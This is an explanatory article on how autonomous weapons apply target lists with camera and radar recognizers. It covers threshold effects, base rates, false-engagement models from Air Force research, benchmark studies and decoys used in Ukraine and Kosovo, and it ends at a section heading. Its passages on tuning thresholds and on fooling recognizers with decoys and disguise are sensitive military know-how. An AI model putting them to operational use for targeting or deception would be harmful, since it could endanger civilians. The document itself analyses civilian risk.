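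Over Syria and Iraq, by contrast, the rules required crews to identify the target visually and lock on before launch, which ruled out letting the missile search for targets, according to the trade magazine UST Media. Orders, rather than the missile's design, kept people in charge of selecting targets there, and those orders do not automatically apply to other users of the missile. Justin Bronk of the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defense think tank, called Brimstone the nearest thing to a fully autonomous weapon in the Ukraine war. Experts believe Britain supplied the first, radar-only version. Bronk says in RUSI's *Ukraine drone warfare reignites the race for killer robots* that this version can find and kill tanks or other vehicles in an area its operators assign, though he was describing a capability rather than a documented strike.

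### How a neural recognizer applies a list

Small attack drones usually carry a camera instead of a radar. A tank's appearance on camera changes with the angle, the light, the mud on its hull and the branches its crew has tied to it. Nobody has managed to write a short rule that covers all of this, so developers train a neural network on examples.

People first draw a box around every vehicle in thousands of images and give each box a label, such as "tank" or "truck". The network starts with arbitrary settings, so its first boxes and labels are mostly wrong. A training program measures the errors, changes the settings slightly to reduce them, and repeats this over the whole collection many times. Developers then copy the finished network onto a small computer in the drone.

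In flight, the network processes several camera frames a second. For each frame, it produces candidate boxes around areas that may contain an object and gives each box a score for every class. Several boxes often cover the same vehicle, so the software keeps the best one and discards the others. It also drops boxes whose scores are below the threshold *t*. It then applies a mask to the remaining boxes. The mask encodes the allowed list, with a 1 for each class the weapon may attack and a 0 for every other class.

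Suppose the network has five classes (tank, personnel carrier, truck, bus and car) and only the first two have a 1 in the mask. If the threshold is 0.9 and an object scores 0.93 as "truck" and 0.05 as "tank", the weapon does not attack. In some networks the scores are independent, so an object could score 0.95 as "truck" and 0.91 as "tank". If the software only checks whether a listed class has reached the threshold, the weapon attacks. A careful designer therefore also requires the listed class to have the highest score.

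The number of pixels a vehicle covers in the image limits how well a weapon can recognize it. A camera 640 pixels wide with a 60-degree field of view covers a strip about 1,150 meters wide at a distance of one kilometer. At that distance, a seven-meter tank takes up about four pixels, too few to distinguish it from a truck. At 100 meters it takes up almost 40. To classify vehicles reliably, a drone that searches from far away needs a better camera or a zoom lens, or it has to fly closer.

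### Objects that were not in the training images

Many recognizers convert their raw scores into percentages that must add up to 100. If *z(c)* is the raw score for class *c*, the usual formula is

*p(c) = exp(z(c)) / Σ exp(z(k))*,

where the sum in the denominator runs over all the classes in the training set. Take a recognizer with the classes tank, truck and car, and a combine harvester, which appeared in none of its training images. The raw scores are 3 for "tank", 1 for "truck" and 0 for "car". The formula turns them into 84, 11 and 4 percent, with rounding. The recognizer cannot return "none of these", so with a threshold of 80 percent the weapon attacks the harvester as a tank.

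The 84 percent shows only that the harvester resembles the training images of tanks more than those of trucks and cars. It is not the probability that the harvester is a tank. Raw scores of –7, –9 and –10 would produce the same percentages, because the formula depends only on the differences between scores. An object that matches every class badly can therefore still get a high percentage for one of them. A participant at the ICRC's 2016 expert meeting said that the machine recognizes an image only on the basis of what it has "seen" before and has no understanding of what the object is.

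Engineers call a recognizer of this kind closed-set, because it treats its list of classes as complete. Many other recognizers can give every vehicle class a low score instead of having to pick one, because they score each class separately or include a "background" class. This works well for fields and houses, which are in the training images. But if those images included no harvesters, a harvester can still get a high score for "tank", because nothing in training corrected that mistake.

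An open-set recognizer adds a test for unfamiliarity. One simple version requires the highest raw score to reach a minimum, say 2. The object with a raw score of –7 fails, so the weapon does not attack it. The harvester with a raw score of 3 still passes, because it resembles a tank by the measures the network uses. Other versions compare the object's internal representation in the network with those of the training examples and reject the object if it is too far from all of them. Every such test also rejects some real targets. A tank under a homemade metal cage may differ from the training examples as much as a harvester does, and crews disguise vehicles to keep them from being recognized.

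The mask cannot do this job, and applying it at the wrong step makes matters worse. Suppose a real truck gets raw scores of 1 for "tank", 4 for "truck" and 2 for "car". If the percentages are calculated over all three classes, "tank" gets 4 percent and the truck is safe. But if a programmer removes the forbidden classes before the percentages are calculated, "tank" is the only class left, so the truck, like any other object, gets 100 percent for "tank". The forbidden classes therefore have to stay in the calculation. An allowed list with two entries may thus need a recognizer trained on dozens of kinds of vehicle, most of them civilian.

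### Following, proposing and choosing

News reports often call a drone "AI-guided" without explaining what the software does. It may only follow an object that a pilot has marked, it may suggest targets for a pilot to choose from, or it may select a target on its own. A target list has a different effect in each case.

Software that follows a marked object does not need to identify its class. It can compare a small patch of the image from one frame to the next and steer toward the best match, whether the object is a bus or a tank, so the pilot has to judge whether it is a proper target. When the software proposes targets, the list determines which objects get a box on the pilot's screen. The pilot can reject a false box but, with only seconds to decide, may trust it. The list determines what the weapon may attack only when the software chooses targets on its own.

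The boundary between following a target and choosing one is less clear in flight. Suppose a pilot marks a tank, the radio link fails and the tank drives behind some trees. If the drone then looks for the nearest object it classes as a tank and finds a different one, it has chosen a new target, although its maker would probably still call the feature "following".

Most of the systems that Ukrainian forces are known to use in large numbers follow a target that the pilot has already selected. The Ukrainian company The Fourth Law says its TFL-1 module guides a drone over roughly the last 500 meters after the pilot has locked on. The American-German company Auterion announced in July 2025 that it would deliver 33,000 guidance kits to Ukraine under a Pentagon contract. Auterion says its Skynode computer can follow a moving target from up to a kilometer away. The figures for range and success come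 from the companies selling these products.

The Ukrainian defense ministry's Avengers software proposes targets. The ministry says it marks vehicles in video from drones and fixed cameras and detects about 12,000 pieces of Russian equipment a week, but that is the ministry's own count and does not show how many detections were wrong. It is less clear whether the HX-2, an attack drone that the German company Helsing makes for Ukraine, proposes targets or chooses them. Helsing says the drone can search for, re-identify and engage targets without a continuous data link, while a human stays "in or on the loop" for critical decisions. "In the loop" means that a person approves each attack, so the drone only proposes targets, whereas "on the loop" means that the drone chooses them and a person can only interrupt.

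The clearest Ukrainian claim that a drone chooses its own targets dates from 2023, when the developers of the Saker Scout said that it could recognize 64 types of Russian military object and had attacked some without an operator, on a small scale. That would be a long list of allowed targets used in combat, but the company is the only source for the claim.

The most specific claim about a Russian weapon concerns a drone called the V2U, which Ukraine's military intelligence agency said in June 2025 could find and select targets on its own. The agency published details of the drone's camera and Chinese-made computer, which contains a processor from the American company Nvidia. This hardware can run a recognizer, but it does not establish which classes Russia had listed or whether an operator approved the attacks. The agency also had its own reason to publicize a Western chip in a Russian weapon.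 Ukrainian officers have made similar claims about some Russian-built Shahed drones. Videos from the Russian Lancet often show a box around the target, which an operator would see in any of the three cases.

### Where the training images come from

A recognizer learns what a tank looks like from images that people have labeled as tanks. Ukraine has an unusual supply of such images. OCHI, a Ukrainian system that gathers video from drone crews, had collected about two million hours of it by the end of 2024, according to its founder, Oleksandr Dmitriev. Footage from the front shows vehicles from above, as a drone would see them, including in snow and smoke. It probably contains many armored vehicles but few school buses or harvesters, because most civilians have left. A recognizer trained only on this footage would be best at telling military vehicles apart and much less prepared for ordinary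 traffic in a town.

Footage is harder to get for rare targets deep inside Russia. On June 1, 2025, Ukraine's security service, the SBU, attacked several Russian airbases with 117 small drones smuggled close to them in trucks. Press reports said that developers had trained the recognition software on Soviet-built bombers at an aviation museum in Poltava, including on the points where a hit would do the most damage. That is plausible, since Russia still flies some of the same types and a museum lets people photograph them from every side. If the reports are right, a narrow class of target may need little combat footage when its members were all built to a few designs.

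Although the recognizer was trained on bombers, the SBU's account suggests that people chose the aircraft and the recognizer helped the drones reach them and hit the right spot. The SBU said that when a drone lost its signal, the software took over and kept it on a planned route to a designated target. President Volodymyr Zelensky said that as many operators as drones took part.

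## How often the wrong object is attacked

A recognizer can reject a listed target, so that the weapon flies past a tank, or accept any other object, so that the weapon attacks a truck. Engineers describe these errors with two rates. The detection rate is the share of listed targets that the recognizer accepts, and the false-alarm rate is the share of all other objects that it accepts. To estimate how many attacks will hit the wrong object, a commander also needs the precision, which is the share of accepted objects that are listed targets. Precision depends on both rates and on the base rate, the share of listed targets among all the objects the weapon will encounter.

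### Few tanks among many trucks

Suppose 1,000 vehicles are on the roads of a district and 20 of them are armored. A recognizer that detects 90 percent of armored vehicles and mistakes 1 percent of the others for armored ones will correctly accept 18 vehicles and wrongly accept about 10. Its precision is therefore about 65 percent, meaning that roughly one in three of the vehicles it accepts is civilian, even though it correctly rejects 99 percent of civilian vehicles.

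If only 2 armored vehicles remain among the 1,000, the recognizer will find 1.8 of them on average and still wrongly accept about 10 civilian vehicles. About 85 percent of its alarms will then be false, even though the software and both of its error rates are unchanged.

With *b* for the base rate, *d* for the detection rate and *f* for the false-alarm rate, the general formula is

*precision = b·d / (b·d + (1 – b)·f)*.

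The ratio of correct alarms to false ones is *(d/f) × b/(1 – b)*. In the example, *d/f* is 90, so the recognizer is 90 times as likely to accept a given tank as a given truck. But there are 49 civilian vehicles for every armored one, so there are fewer than two correct alarms for each false one. With only 2 armored vehicles, there are 499 civilian vehicles for every armored one, and false alarms outnumber correct ones by more than five to one.

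Detecting more of the armored vehicles hardly improves precision. A recognizer that found all 20 would still have a precision of only 67 percent. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1 percent instead raises precision to about 95 percent, but it falls to 64 percent when only 2 vehicles are armored. The same software can therefore be fairly safe near a front line that civilians have left but dangerous in a town 30 kilometers behind it.

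### A munition that can attack only once

A false alarm from a surveillance camera takes up a few seconds of someone's attention, but a loitering munition that acts on one destroys itself and never reaches any real target farther along its route. The U.S. Air Force had to deal with this problem in its Low-Cost Autonomous Attack System (LOCAAS), a small jet-powered munition that could search for up to 30 minutes. The Federation of American Scientists gives a price goal of no more than $30,000 each. A laser radar measured the shapes of objects on the ground, and software compared them with the shapes of its targets.

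In one test, which Warwick reported in FlightGlobal, a Cessna released an unpowered version of the munition 1.8 kilometers from an array of tanks with a Scud missile launcher among them. The munition selected the launcher, and the manufacturer said it would have scored a direct hit if it had carried a warhead. That is a respectable result for distinguishing one military vehicle from another, but it is weak evidence of how the munition would perform on a road with delivery trucks.

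Researchers at the Air Force Institute of Technology modeled how false alarms affect a munition of this kind. *Modeling Considerations for Wide Area Search Munition Effectiveness Analysis* (Jacques, 2002) gives the basic model. It assumes that one real target is equally likely to be anywhere in the search area and that lookalikes are scattered at random across the area. The munition sweeps the area once and attacks the first object it classifies as a target.

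Let *λ* be the average number of lookalikes that the munition would accept if it searched the whole area without attacking. This is the expected number of lookalikes multiplied by the false-alarm rate. With 100 lookalikes and a rate of 1 percent, *λ* is 1. Let *p* be the chance that the munition accepts the real target when it encounters it.

After the munition has searched a fraction *x* of the area, the chance that it has not yet attacked a lookalike is *e^(–λx)*. The target may be at any point of the route, so the chance of reaching it is the average of this expression for all *x* from 0 to 1, which is *(1 – e^(–λ))/λ*. The munition must then also accept the target, so

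*chance of attacking the real target = p(1 – e^(–λ))/λ*.

It finishes the search without attacking only if it rejects the real target and accepts no lookalike anywhere, which has the probability *(1 – p)e^(–λ)*. All remaining cases are false engagements. Kish, Jacques and Pachter (2005), in *Optimal Control of Sensor Threshold for Autonomous Wide Area Search Munitions*, derive the same two results. For a munition that accepts the real target 90 percent of the time, they give these figures:

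| Lookalikes it would accept (*λ*) | Attacks the real target | False engagement | No attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 86% | 5% | 9% |
| 0.5 | 71% | 23% | 6% |
| 1 | 57% | 39% | 4% |
| 2 | 39% | 60% | 1% |
| 5 | 18% | 82% | under 1% |

These figures assume that the target is there. If the intelligence was old and the tank has left, every attack is a false engagement, and the chance of one is *1 – e^(–λ)*. For *λ* = 1 that is 63 percent instead of 39, because the munition can no longer be used on a real target first.

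Jacques measures false alarms per square kilometer and calls this rate the most critical factor in the success of such munitions. In his example of a 50-square-kilometer area, success begins to drop quickly once the munition would accept more than one lookalike as a target per 100 square kilometers, which corresponds to a *λ* of 0.5. The rate depends on the target and the terrain. A munition looking for a Scud launcher in the desert will find few objects of that size and shape, but one looking for a command van around a highway intersection will find many. "Scud launcher" is therefore a much safer entry on an allowed list than "command van", even if the recognizer is equally good at both.

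### Where to set the threshold

Kish and colleagues calculate how the threshold trades missed targets against false engagements in an area with one target and an average of 25 lookalikes. They assume a curve that gives the false-alarm rate for each detection rate. With no limit on false engagements, the munition is most likely to hit the target at a detection rate of 72 percent, where the false-alarm rate is about 2.5 percent. It then attacks the real target in 53.5 percent of flights and a lookalike in 31.8 percent.

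A higher detection rate would make the results worse. At 90 percent, the same curve gives a false-alarm rate of about 8 percent, and the munition would hit the target in only 38 percent of flights and a lookalike in 61 percent. It would nearly always recognize the target if it reached it, but it would usually attack a lookalike first.

If planners allow false engagements in at most 20 percent of flights, the best detection rate falls to 56 percent and the munition attacks the real target in 48.3 percent of flights. Successful attacks fall by 5 percentage points and false ones by 12. More than twice as many munitions finish the search without attacking anything, which is expensive but harms nobody.

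The unrestricted choice leads to a false engagement in almost a third of flights because the calculation counts only the loss of the munition, whether it hits a wooden dummy, a wreck or a full bus. The passengers' lives are considered only through the limit that planners set, and planners cannot calculate whether 20 percent is tolerable.

Kish and colleagues also let the threshold change during the flight. Without a limit on false engagements, the best schedule accepts weaker and weaker matches as the search nears its end, because little time remains to find a better target. They call this a "go for broke" tactic. Article 36 would prohibit target profiles that change in this way during use. In this scenario, its rule would hinder an attacker very little, since the changing threshold does at most 3.4 percent better than a constant one.

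The gain is much larger if the attacker knows roughly where the target is and the munition searches outward from that point. The ideal schedule then accepts nothing beyond a certain distance, where lookalikes are still common but the target is unlikely to be. A planner can get much the same benefit by shrinking the search area. Limiting the area therefore reduces *λ* directly, whereas the target list can reduce it only through the recognizer.

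The calculation depends on an accurate estimate of the number of lookalikes. Kish and colleagues expect planners to take this estimate from intelligence on the enemy's order of battle, which Rosario's 2007 thesis from the same institute, *Optimal Sensor Threshold Control and the Weapon Operating Characteristic*, describes as readily available. But an order of battle lists the enemy's units and equipment, not civilian vehicles such as tractors, and the number of trucks on a road can change severalfold between noon and midnight.

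Another way to reduce false engagements is to send two munitions and let them attack only if both identify the same object as a target. In a simulation by Jacques, this raised the chance of success from 20 to 49 percent where false alarms were frequent. Where false alarms were rare, the chance fell slightly, from 72 to 70 percent, because the second munition sometimes rejected a real target. The gain is probably overstated, since the simulation treated the two munitions' errors as independent.

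Jacques shows why the errors of two munitions would not be independent. In his example, 60 percent of the lookalikes are of a type that the recognizer accepts as a target 5 percent of the time, 10 percent are of a type it accepts 10 percent of the time, and 30 percent are of a type it accepts 20 percent of the time. The first munition's false-alarm rate is 10 percent. But a lookalike it accepts is probably of the type most often accepted, so the second munition has a 14.5 percent chance of accepting it too. If both munitions ran the same software and approached the same truck from the same side, the second would repeat the first's error far more often than that.

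### Scores on images of military vehicles

LOCAAS never entered service, and it used an earlier generation of recognizer. Most tests published in 2025 and 2026 use neural networks, which draw a box around each object they detect and label it. Testers usually count a box as correct if it has the right label and overlaps by at least half with a box a person drew. The most common score, average precision, summarizes precision across all confidence thresholds, and testers then average it over the classes.

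In *Comparative Analysis of Military Detection Using Drone Imagery Across Multiple Visual Spectrums*, Shuvo, Panth and colleagues (2026) trained a small network, of the kind that can run on a drone, using a dataset of 1,700 drone images. The dataset has seven classes: artillery, missile, radar, multiple rocket launcher, soldier, tank and vehicle. Average precision was between 60 and 70 percent, depending on how they had altered the images. At a single threshold, the network found 56 to 67 percent of the objects, and 25 to 38 percent of the boxes it drew were wrong.

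Shuvo and colleagues describe some of these images as thermal or night vision, but they made them by recoloring ordinary photographs. The "thermal" version is the gray one with its contrast stretched and false colors added, so it contains no heat information, yet it scored 8 points higher. The difference may be due more to variation between training runs than to sensors.

Networks do worse on military scenes if developers have trained them only on civilian images. TNO, a Dutch research organization, tested this with several European defense companies, using footage that none of the networks could have seen before. *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best average precision on drone footage was 27.1 percent, after extra training on civilian drone images from Chinese cities.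 No network reached 10 percent on a stricter version of the score for small objects seen from the air.

These figures are low partly because of how the networks were scored. Some networks drew a box around a tank's hull and left out the gun barrel, which reduced the overlap with the hand-drawn box. A drone would have attacked the tank anyway. On the other hand, Liezenga and colleagues merged tanks, trucks, cars and vans into one class, "vehicle", because the civilian training images contained no tanks. Their networks therefore did not have to tell a tank from a van, which a target list depends on.

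Classification is easier when the vehicle fills the picture. Another TNO study, *Occlusion Robustness of CLIP for Military Vehicle Classification* (van Woerden, Burghouts and colleagues, 2025), tested neural networks on about 50 public photographs of each of 18 military vehicle types, from the T-72 tank to a truck. The networks match images with written descriptions, so they need no special training on these vehicles. The largest network classified 88.5 percent of the vehicles correctly.

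The researchers then covered parts of the images. With about 80 percent of the image hidden, one network lost 22 percentage points when the cover was a few broad bars, but 60 points when it was fine streaks like rain. Broad bars leave whole parts of a vehicle visible, such as a turret or a row of wheels, while fine streaks break up every part.

Training a smaller network on 16 images of each type raised its accuracy on clear photographs from 55.6 to 88.0 percent. Most of this gain disappeared in simulated snow, which a developer who tested only on clear photographs would have missed. Averaged over all amounts of snow, from none to total cover, the reported scores work out to about 30 percent accuracy before the training and 32 percent after.

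### New places, sensors and angles

The average over a test set can hide large differences between places. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Alblas, Liezenga and colleagues (2026) tested one of the networks from the earlier TNO study on 289 pictures of vehicles from three videos filmed in Ukraine. The network had to sort the vehicles into broad types, such as self-propelled artillery. It was right 81 percent of the time on the first video, 45 percent on the second and 88 percent on the third. Accuracy varied with the quality of the video, and a commander will rarely know beforehand which of the three videos the footage from the next flight will resemble.

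The most detailed evidence on the effect of changed surroundings comes from synthetic aperture radar (SAR) images, which aircraft make by combining the echoes they receive at many points along their path. For more than 25 years, developers have tested their systems on MSTAR, an American set of such images that shows ten types of vehicle, and networks now score about 99 percent on it. Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, blacked out a large square in the middle of every image, leaving only a narrow frame of ground, and trained a network on these frames. The network still named the vehicle correctly in 73 percent of cases, compared with 10 percent for guessing. The training and test images of each vehicle show similar ground, so a network can get most of its score from the ground alone.

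A newer dataset, *ATRNet-STAR* (2025), covers 40 types of civilian vehicle in several kinds of terrain. Shaya trained a network on images from sandstone and bare soil, and its accuracy was 96.8 percent on new images from the same terrain. In factory grounds, city streets and woodland, its accuracy was 22.8 percent. When he removed the background from the images, this rose to 30.8 percent. The network's reliance on the backgrounds it was trained on therefore explains only a small part of the drop.

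Networks recognize targets less accurately from angles far from those in their training images. Shaya trained networks on images taken from some angles above the horizon and tested them at others. Accuracy averaged 57 percent when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees away, 39 percent at 30 degrees and 26 percent at 45 degrees. Training on more angles without increasing the total number of images did not help. When a drone searches from a shallow angle and then dives steeply onto its target, its viewing angle changes by this much in seconds.

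One of Shaya's results is a particular problem for allowed lists. He gave the network training images at the test angle for most classes but withheld them for a few. At a gap of 45 degrees, accuracy on those few classes fell to 9.0 percent, compared with 22.4 percent when no class had images at that angle. The network assigned most of the affected vehicles to classes that did have such images. Frontline footage probably has a similar imbalance, with many tanks and few harvesters. If the effect carries over, adding images of tanks could make the recognizer more likely to mistake a harvester for a tank.

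These drops in score do not measure how often a weapon would attack the wrong object. Shaya's network had to tell 40 civilian vehicle models apart, so mistaking one car for another counted as an error. A weapon only has to distinguish both from a tank, which is easier. The results do show that a score from one place and angle is weak evidence of performance at another. Pretraining on 180,000 radar images did not solve the problem. The pretrained network relied even more on the background and scored 16.8 percent in the new terrain.

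Cameras have similar difficulties. In *Adapting Vehicle Detectors for Aerial Imagery to Unseen Domains with Weak Supervision*, Fang, Jeon and colleagues (2025) at Carnegie Mellon University and the U.S. Army Research Laboratory find that networks detect vehicles from the air less well when roads, buildings, vehicle types, light and camera angle differ from those in the training images. Adapting a network to the new place raised average precision by 4 to 23 percent over training on the original place alone. Adaptation requires images from the new place and changes the network after its developers have tested it. *RGB-to-IR image translation for infrared vehicle detection in unseen UAV domains* (2026) reports that heat-camera images differ substantially even within a single dataset because of weather, time of day, altitude and the sensor itself.

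The effect of season is harder to isolate. Liezenga and colleagues' footage includes snow in Norway and rain in France, but all the ground footage came from Norway and all the drone footage from France. A difference in scores could be due to the snow, the place or the viewpoint.

### Why a benchmark score is not a false-engagement rate

In a hypothetical test with 500 tanks and 500 trucks, recognizer A rejects 50 of the tanks and accepts none of the trucks. Recognizer B accepts all the tanks and also 50 of the trucks. Both are right 95 percent of the time. At these error rates, in the district with 20 armored vehicles and 980 others, A would find 18 armored vehicles and raise no false alarms, while B would find all 20 and wrongly accept 98 civilian vehicles.

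Accuracy counts all mistakes equally, though only some lead to an attack on an unlisted object. The 18-type test by van Woerden and colleagues counts it as an error when the network labels a T-72 as a T-90. If both tanks are on the list, the attack is still on a listed target, so Jacques does not count such a mix-up as a false attack. The same test contains no buses, cars or tractors, so a network could get a perfect score and still classify every bus as a listed target.

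Precision, the share of a network's detections that are correct, depends on the mix of objects in the test. Shuvo and colleagues report a precision of up to 75 percent on images chosen because they show military equipment. On a road where one vehicle in 500 is armored, the same network would have a much lower precision. Average precision is even less informative about wrongful attacks, because it covers thresholds that the weapon will never use. A weapon uses one threshold at a time, and the relevant measure is how many civilian objects of each kind it would classify as targets at that threshold.

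A useful report of a weapon's errors would be a table with a column for each kind of object the weapon may meet and a row for each label it may assign. Jacques uses such a table, called a confusion matrix, and notes that separate columns for different civilian vehicles let planners estimate the harm to them. Planners multiply the false-alarm rate for each kind of vehicle by the number expected in the area, then add the results to get *λ*, the expected number of false alarms. If 200 buses have a rate of 0.1 percent and 10 harvesters have a rate of 8 percent, *λ* is 0.2 + 0.8 = 1.0. The harvesters account for four-fifths of the total, which an average rate for all 210 vehicles would not show.

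### What testing can show

A false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent is too low to notice in a small test. If the true rate is *f*, the chance of seeing no false alarms in *n* independent trials is *(1 – f)^n*. Testers can rule out, with 95 percent confidence, any rate for which this chance is below 5 percent. Setting *(1 – f)^n* equal to 0.05 and solving for *f* gives an upper limit of approximately *3/n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 300 trials without a false alarm, testers can be 95 percent confident that the rate is below 1 percent. Showing with the same confidence that it is below 0.1 percent takes about 3,000 trials without a false alarm.

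One false alarm in *n* trials raises the 95 percent upper bound on the error rate from about 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*, so the testers would need about 4,700 trials rather than 3,000 to support a claim that the rate is below 1 in 1,000. Even if all three flights of the unpowered LOCAAS were free of error, the upper bound would be 63 percent.

Filming one bus for 100 seconds at 30 frames a second produces 3,000 frames but not the 3,000 independent trials needed, because every frame shows the same bus. Liezenga and colleagues used 3,316 frames from 80 videos, about 41 from each. If the errors within a video had a correlation of 0.5, an invented but moderate value, the frames would be worth roughly 160 independent trials. If a test of that size produced no false alarms, it would bound the false-alarm rate at about 2 percent, not 0.1 percent.

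Testers can carry the seeker under an aircraft, fly it over ordinary traffic and record what it would have attacked, without expending a munition for each trial. Jacques recommends such flights for filling in the confusion matrix. He adds that the density of lookalikes still has to be varied according to the terrain, because flights over a test range cannot supply that figure.

Even 3,000 clean trials may not be enough. The false-alarm rate could still be as high as 0.1 percent, and a munition that searches an area with 1,000 civilian vehicles would then have a *λ* of up to 1. According to the search model, it could attack the wrong object in 39 percent of its flights. Lowering this to 5 percent requires a false-alarm rate of 0.01 percent, and it would take about 30,000 clean trials to show that the rate is that low.

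The bound also applies only to traffic like that in the test. Suppose the recognizer accepts every combine harvester as a tank and makes no other mistakes. If one civilian vehicle in 5,000 is a harvester in winter, there is a better than even chance that 3,000 winter trials include none and the software passes. In August, one vehicle in 50 may be a harvester, which would make the false-alarm rate 2 percent. Testers can guard against this by including rare vehicles that resemble the targets, but only the ones they think of. The bound also doesn't cover errors caused by objects that enemies design to fool the recognizer, or by updates that alter it after the test.

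### People misidentify vehicles too

Supporters of autonomous weapons often reply, correctly, that human operators also attack the wrong objects. In the 1991 Gulf War, friendly fire caused roughly a quarter of American battle deaths, in many cases because crews mistook American vehicles for Iraqi ones. In 2003, an F-16 pilot fired at an American Patriot radar.

A quarter of battle deaths is not an error rate, because the share also depends on how many Americans Iraqi forces killed. Calculating a false-alarm rate would require knowing how many friendly vehicles the crews saw and correctly spared, and casualty records do not contain that. In many of the mistakes, the crews correctly recognized a tank but were wrong about whose it was. As with the Patriot radar, a limit on target class would not prevent this error.

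To compare people and software fairly, testers would have to show both the same footage, give them the same time to decide, and count the civilian vehicles that each accepts as targets. Even this test would leave out much of what operators can do, such as watching a truck for several minutes, noticing that people are loading furniture onto it, asking a unit on the ground, or deciding that they do not know. Tired operators with three seconds left before the video link fails can do none of this, and the software may well be better in that situation.

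Rare targets are a problem for people too. If an observer judges every vehicle in a district with 2 tanks among 1,000 vehicles, and mistakes 1 percent of the civilian ones for tanks, about 85 percent of the vehicles the observer identifies as tanks will be civilian. But people seldom search that way. Most pilots fly to a place where someone has already reported a tank, which raises the base rate before they look. Comparing an autonomous weapon with people is therefore fairest when the weapon searches a small area after a recent report, and least fair when it patrols a district for hours.

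Even at equal error rates, autonomous munitions could claim more victims than piloted drones, because a few people can launch a hundred of them, whereas one pilot usually flies one attack drone at a time. If each of the hundred searches a separate area with a *λ* of 0.1, about five will attack the wrong object. Different pilots also tend to make different mistakes, while copies of one recognizer share the same weaknesses, so a type of truck that one munition mistakes for a target is in danger from all of them.

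A weapon can combine automatic recognition with a human operator. Lockheed Martin tested LOCAAS with an operator in the loop in October 2005, according to DefenceTalk's *Successfull Flight Test of the Low-Cost Autonomous Attack System* (2005). In the district with 20 armored vehicles, an operator who rejected nine out of ten false alarms and no correct detections would reduce the false alarms from about 10 to 1 and raise the precision from 65 to about 95 percent. Cutting the recognizer's false-alarm rate to a tenth would have the same effect. An operator who approved every target the recognizer marked would not remove any of the 10 false alarms.

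## Decoys and disguised vehicles

Most published error rates are for vehicles that nobody has altered to fool a recognizer. In a war, the enemy has reason to fool it. They can build plywood or rubber decoys that match a listed class, so that weapons destroy themselves on worthless objects. They can also disguise a real tank so that the recognizer no longer classifies it as a tank and the weapon flies past.

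### Opposite demands on the threshold

An attacker has reason to raise the recognition threshold if too many munitions are lost to decoys, and to lower it if they keep missing tanks under nets. Suppose a recognizer scores how closely each object matches "tank", and gives a bare tank 0.95, a good inflatable copy 0.92, a tractor with a front loader 0.72 and a tank under a net 0.70. At a threshold of 0.94 the weapon attacks only the bare tank, and at 0.9 it also attacks the copy. Any threshold low enough for the weapon to attack the netted tank will also make it attack the tractor, because the tractor scores higher.

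Loosening the recognizer's threshold to detect more disguised vehicles also puts more civilian vehicles at risk. In the district with 20 armored vehicles and 980 civilian ones, if camouflage nets cut the detection rate from 90 to 50 percent and the false-alarm rate is 1 percent, the recognizer accepts 10 armored vehicles and about 10 civilian ones as targets. If a looser threshold raises detection to 80 percent and false alarms to 4 percent, it accepts 16 armored vehicles and about 39 civilian ones, which is 6 more armored vehicles and 29 more civilian ones.

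### Wood, metal and rubber in Ukraine

In the summer of 2022, Ukraine set out wooden decoys of the HIMARS, an American truck-mounted rocket launcher. The Washington Post reported in August that the decoys had drawn at least 10 Russian Kalibr cruise missiles. Ukrainska Pravda's *Destroy me quickly* (2024) says this happened in their first week of use, while Army Recognition, relaying the Post's article, says it took a few weeks. Estimates of the missile's price range from $1 million to $6.5 million, so ten would have cost Russia between $10 million and $65 million. The count comes from Ukraine, but an American diplomat said at the time that Russia claimed to have hit more HIMARS than Ukraine had received.

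The Ukrainian steel group Metinvest makes decoy copies of radars and artillery. It had given the army more than 250 of them, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine starts utilizing iron decoy equipment to deceive Russian strike drones*. Euromaidan Press also cites a CNN report that Russian forces had destroyed several hundred. A copy of the M777 howitzer costs about £800, compared with about £3 million for the real gun, according to the NZ Herald. The copy has a drainpipe for a barrel, and soldiers can put it up in half an hour.

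Russia buys some of its decoys from China. TechRadar's *From inflatable Chinese jets to fake F-16s* summarizes a Daily Telegraph investigation that found Chinese companies selling inflatable tanks, missile launchers and aircraft, some of the aircraft for several hundred dollars. Russia has imported at least $121.8 million worth of goods from China under the customs code that covers these decoys, but the code also covers camping and sports equipment, so the figure does not show what Russia spent on decoys.

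In most of these cases of weapons striking decoys, a person chose the target. Planners enter a Kalibr missile's destination before launch, and the operator of a Lancet drone watches its video. Shevchenko's *Inflatable tanks and flat-pack guns* describes a video of a drone blowing up a tank, which pro-war Russian accounts shared in June 2023. A laughing Ukrainian soldier then filmed the wreck of what he called his wooden tank. These cases are good evidence that decoys fool people who study drone footage, but they do not measure how often target-recognition software mistakes a decoy for a real target. The software would probably do no better than people against a careful copy, since it works from the same picture and has less information about the surroundings.

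Decoys are especially effective against a munition that attacks the first match it finds. In Jacques's search model, adding five decoys that the recognizer nearly always mistakes for targets would raise *λ*, the expected number of false matches in a full search, from 0.1 to about 5. The share of flights that hit the real target would fall from 86 to 18 percent.

### Silent radars and false signals

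To escape anti-radiation missiles during the Kosovo war of 1999, Yugoslav radar crews kept many radars off, transmitted only briefly and moved often. NATO aircraft fired hundreds of these missiles, yet most of Yugoslavia's mobile missile batteries survived the war. The tactics also made the batteries much less effective, because a radar that is off cannot guide a missile. They shot down only two crewed NATO aircraft in eleven weeks.

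Yugoslav troops also set out dummy tanks and guns. In September 1999 NATO credited its aircraft with hits on 93 tanks, but investigators on the ground had found far fewer wrecks. Yugoslav forces may have removed some wrecks, so the difference does not show how many decoys NATO hit.

Decoys for weapons that home on radar are harder to build than plywood guns, because they must emit a signal that matches an entry in the weapon's library. There is little evidence for the popular story that Yugoslav troops lured missiles with microwave ovens during the Kosovo war. A weapon that checks pulse timing should ignore an oven, though one that accepts any strong signal in a wide band might not. A narrow library therefore protects well against crude emitters but poorly against a transmitter built to imitate one of its entries.

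Ukraine uses decoys to protect its Patriot batteries. The Modern War Institute at West Point describes teams that stay near a decoy, move its fake radar and launchers, and tend to it after a strike so that Russian observers believe they hit something real. Russia published video of what it called an Iskander missile strike on two Patriot launchers and a radar near the port of Yuzhne. According to the Kyiv Post, Ukraine's air force commander replied that the missile had hit decoys, but both sides had an interest in their own version.

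### Tires on wings and shells over tanks

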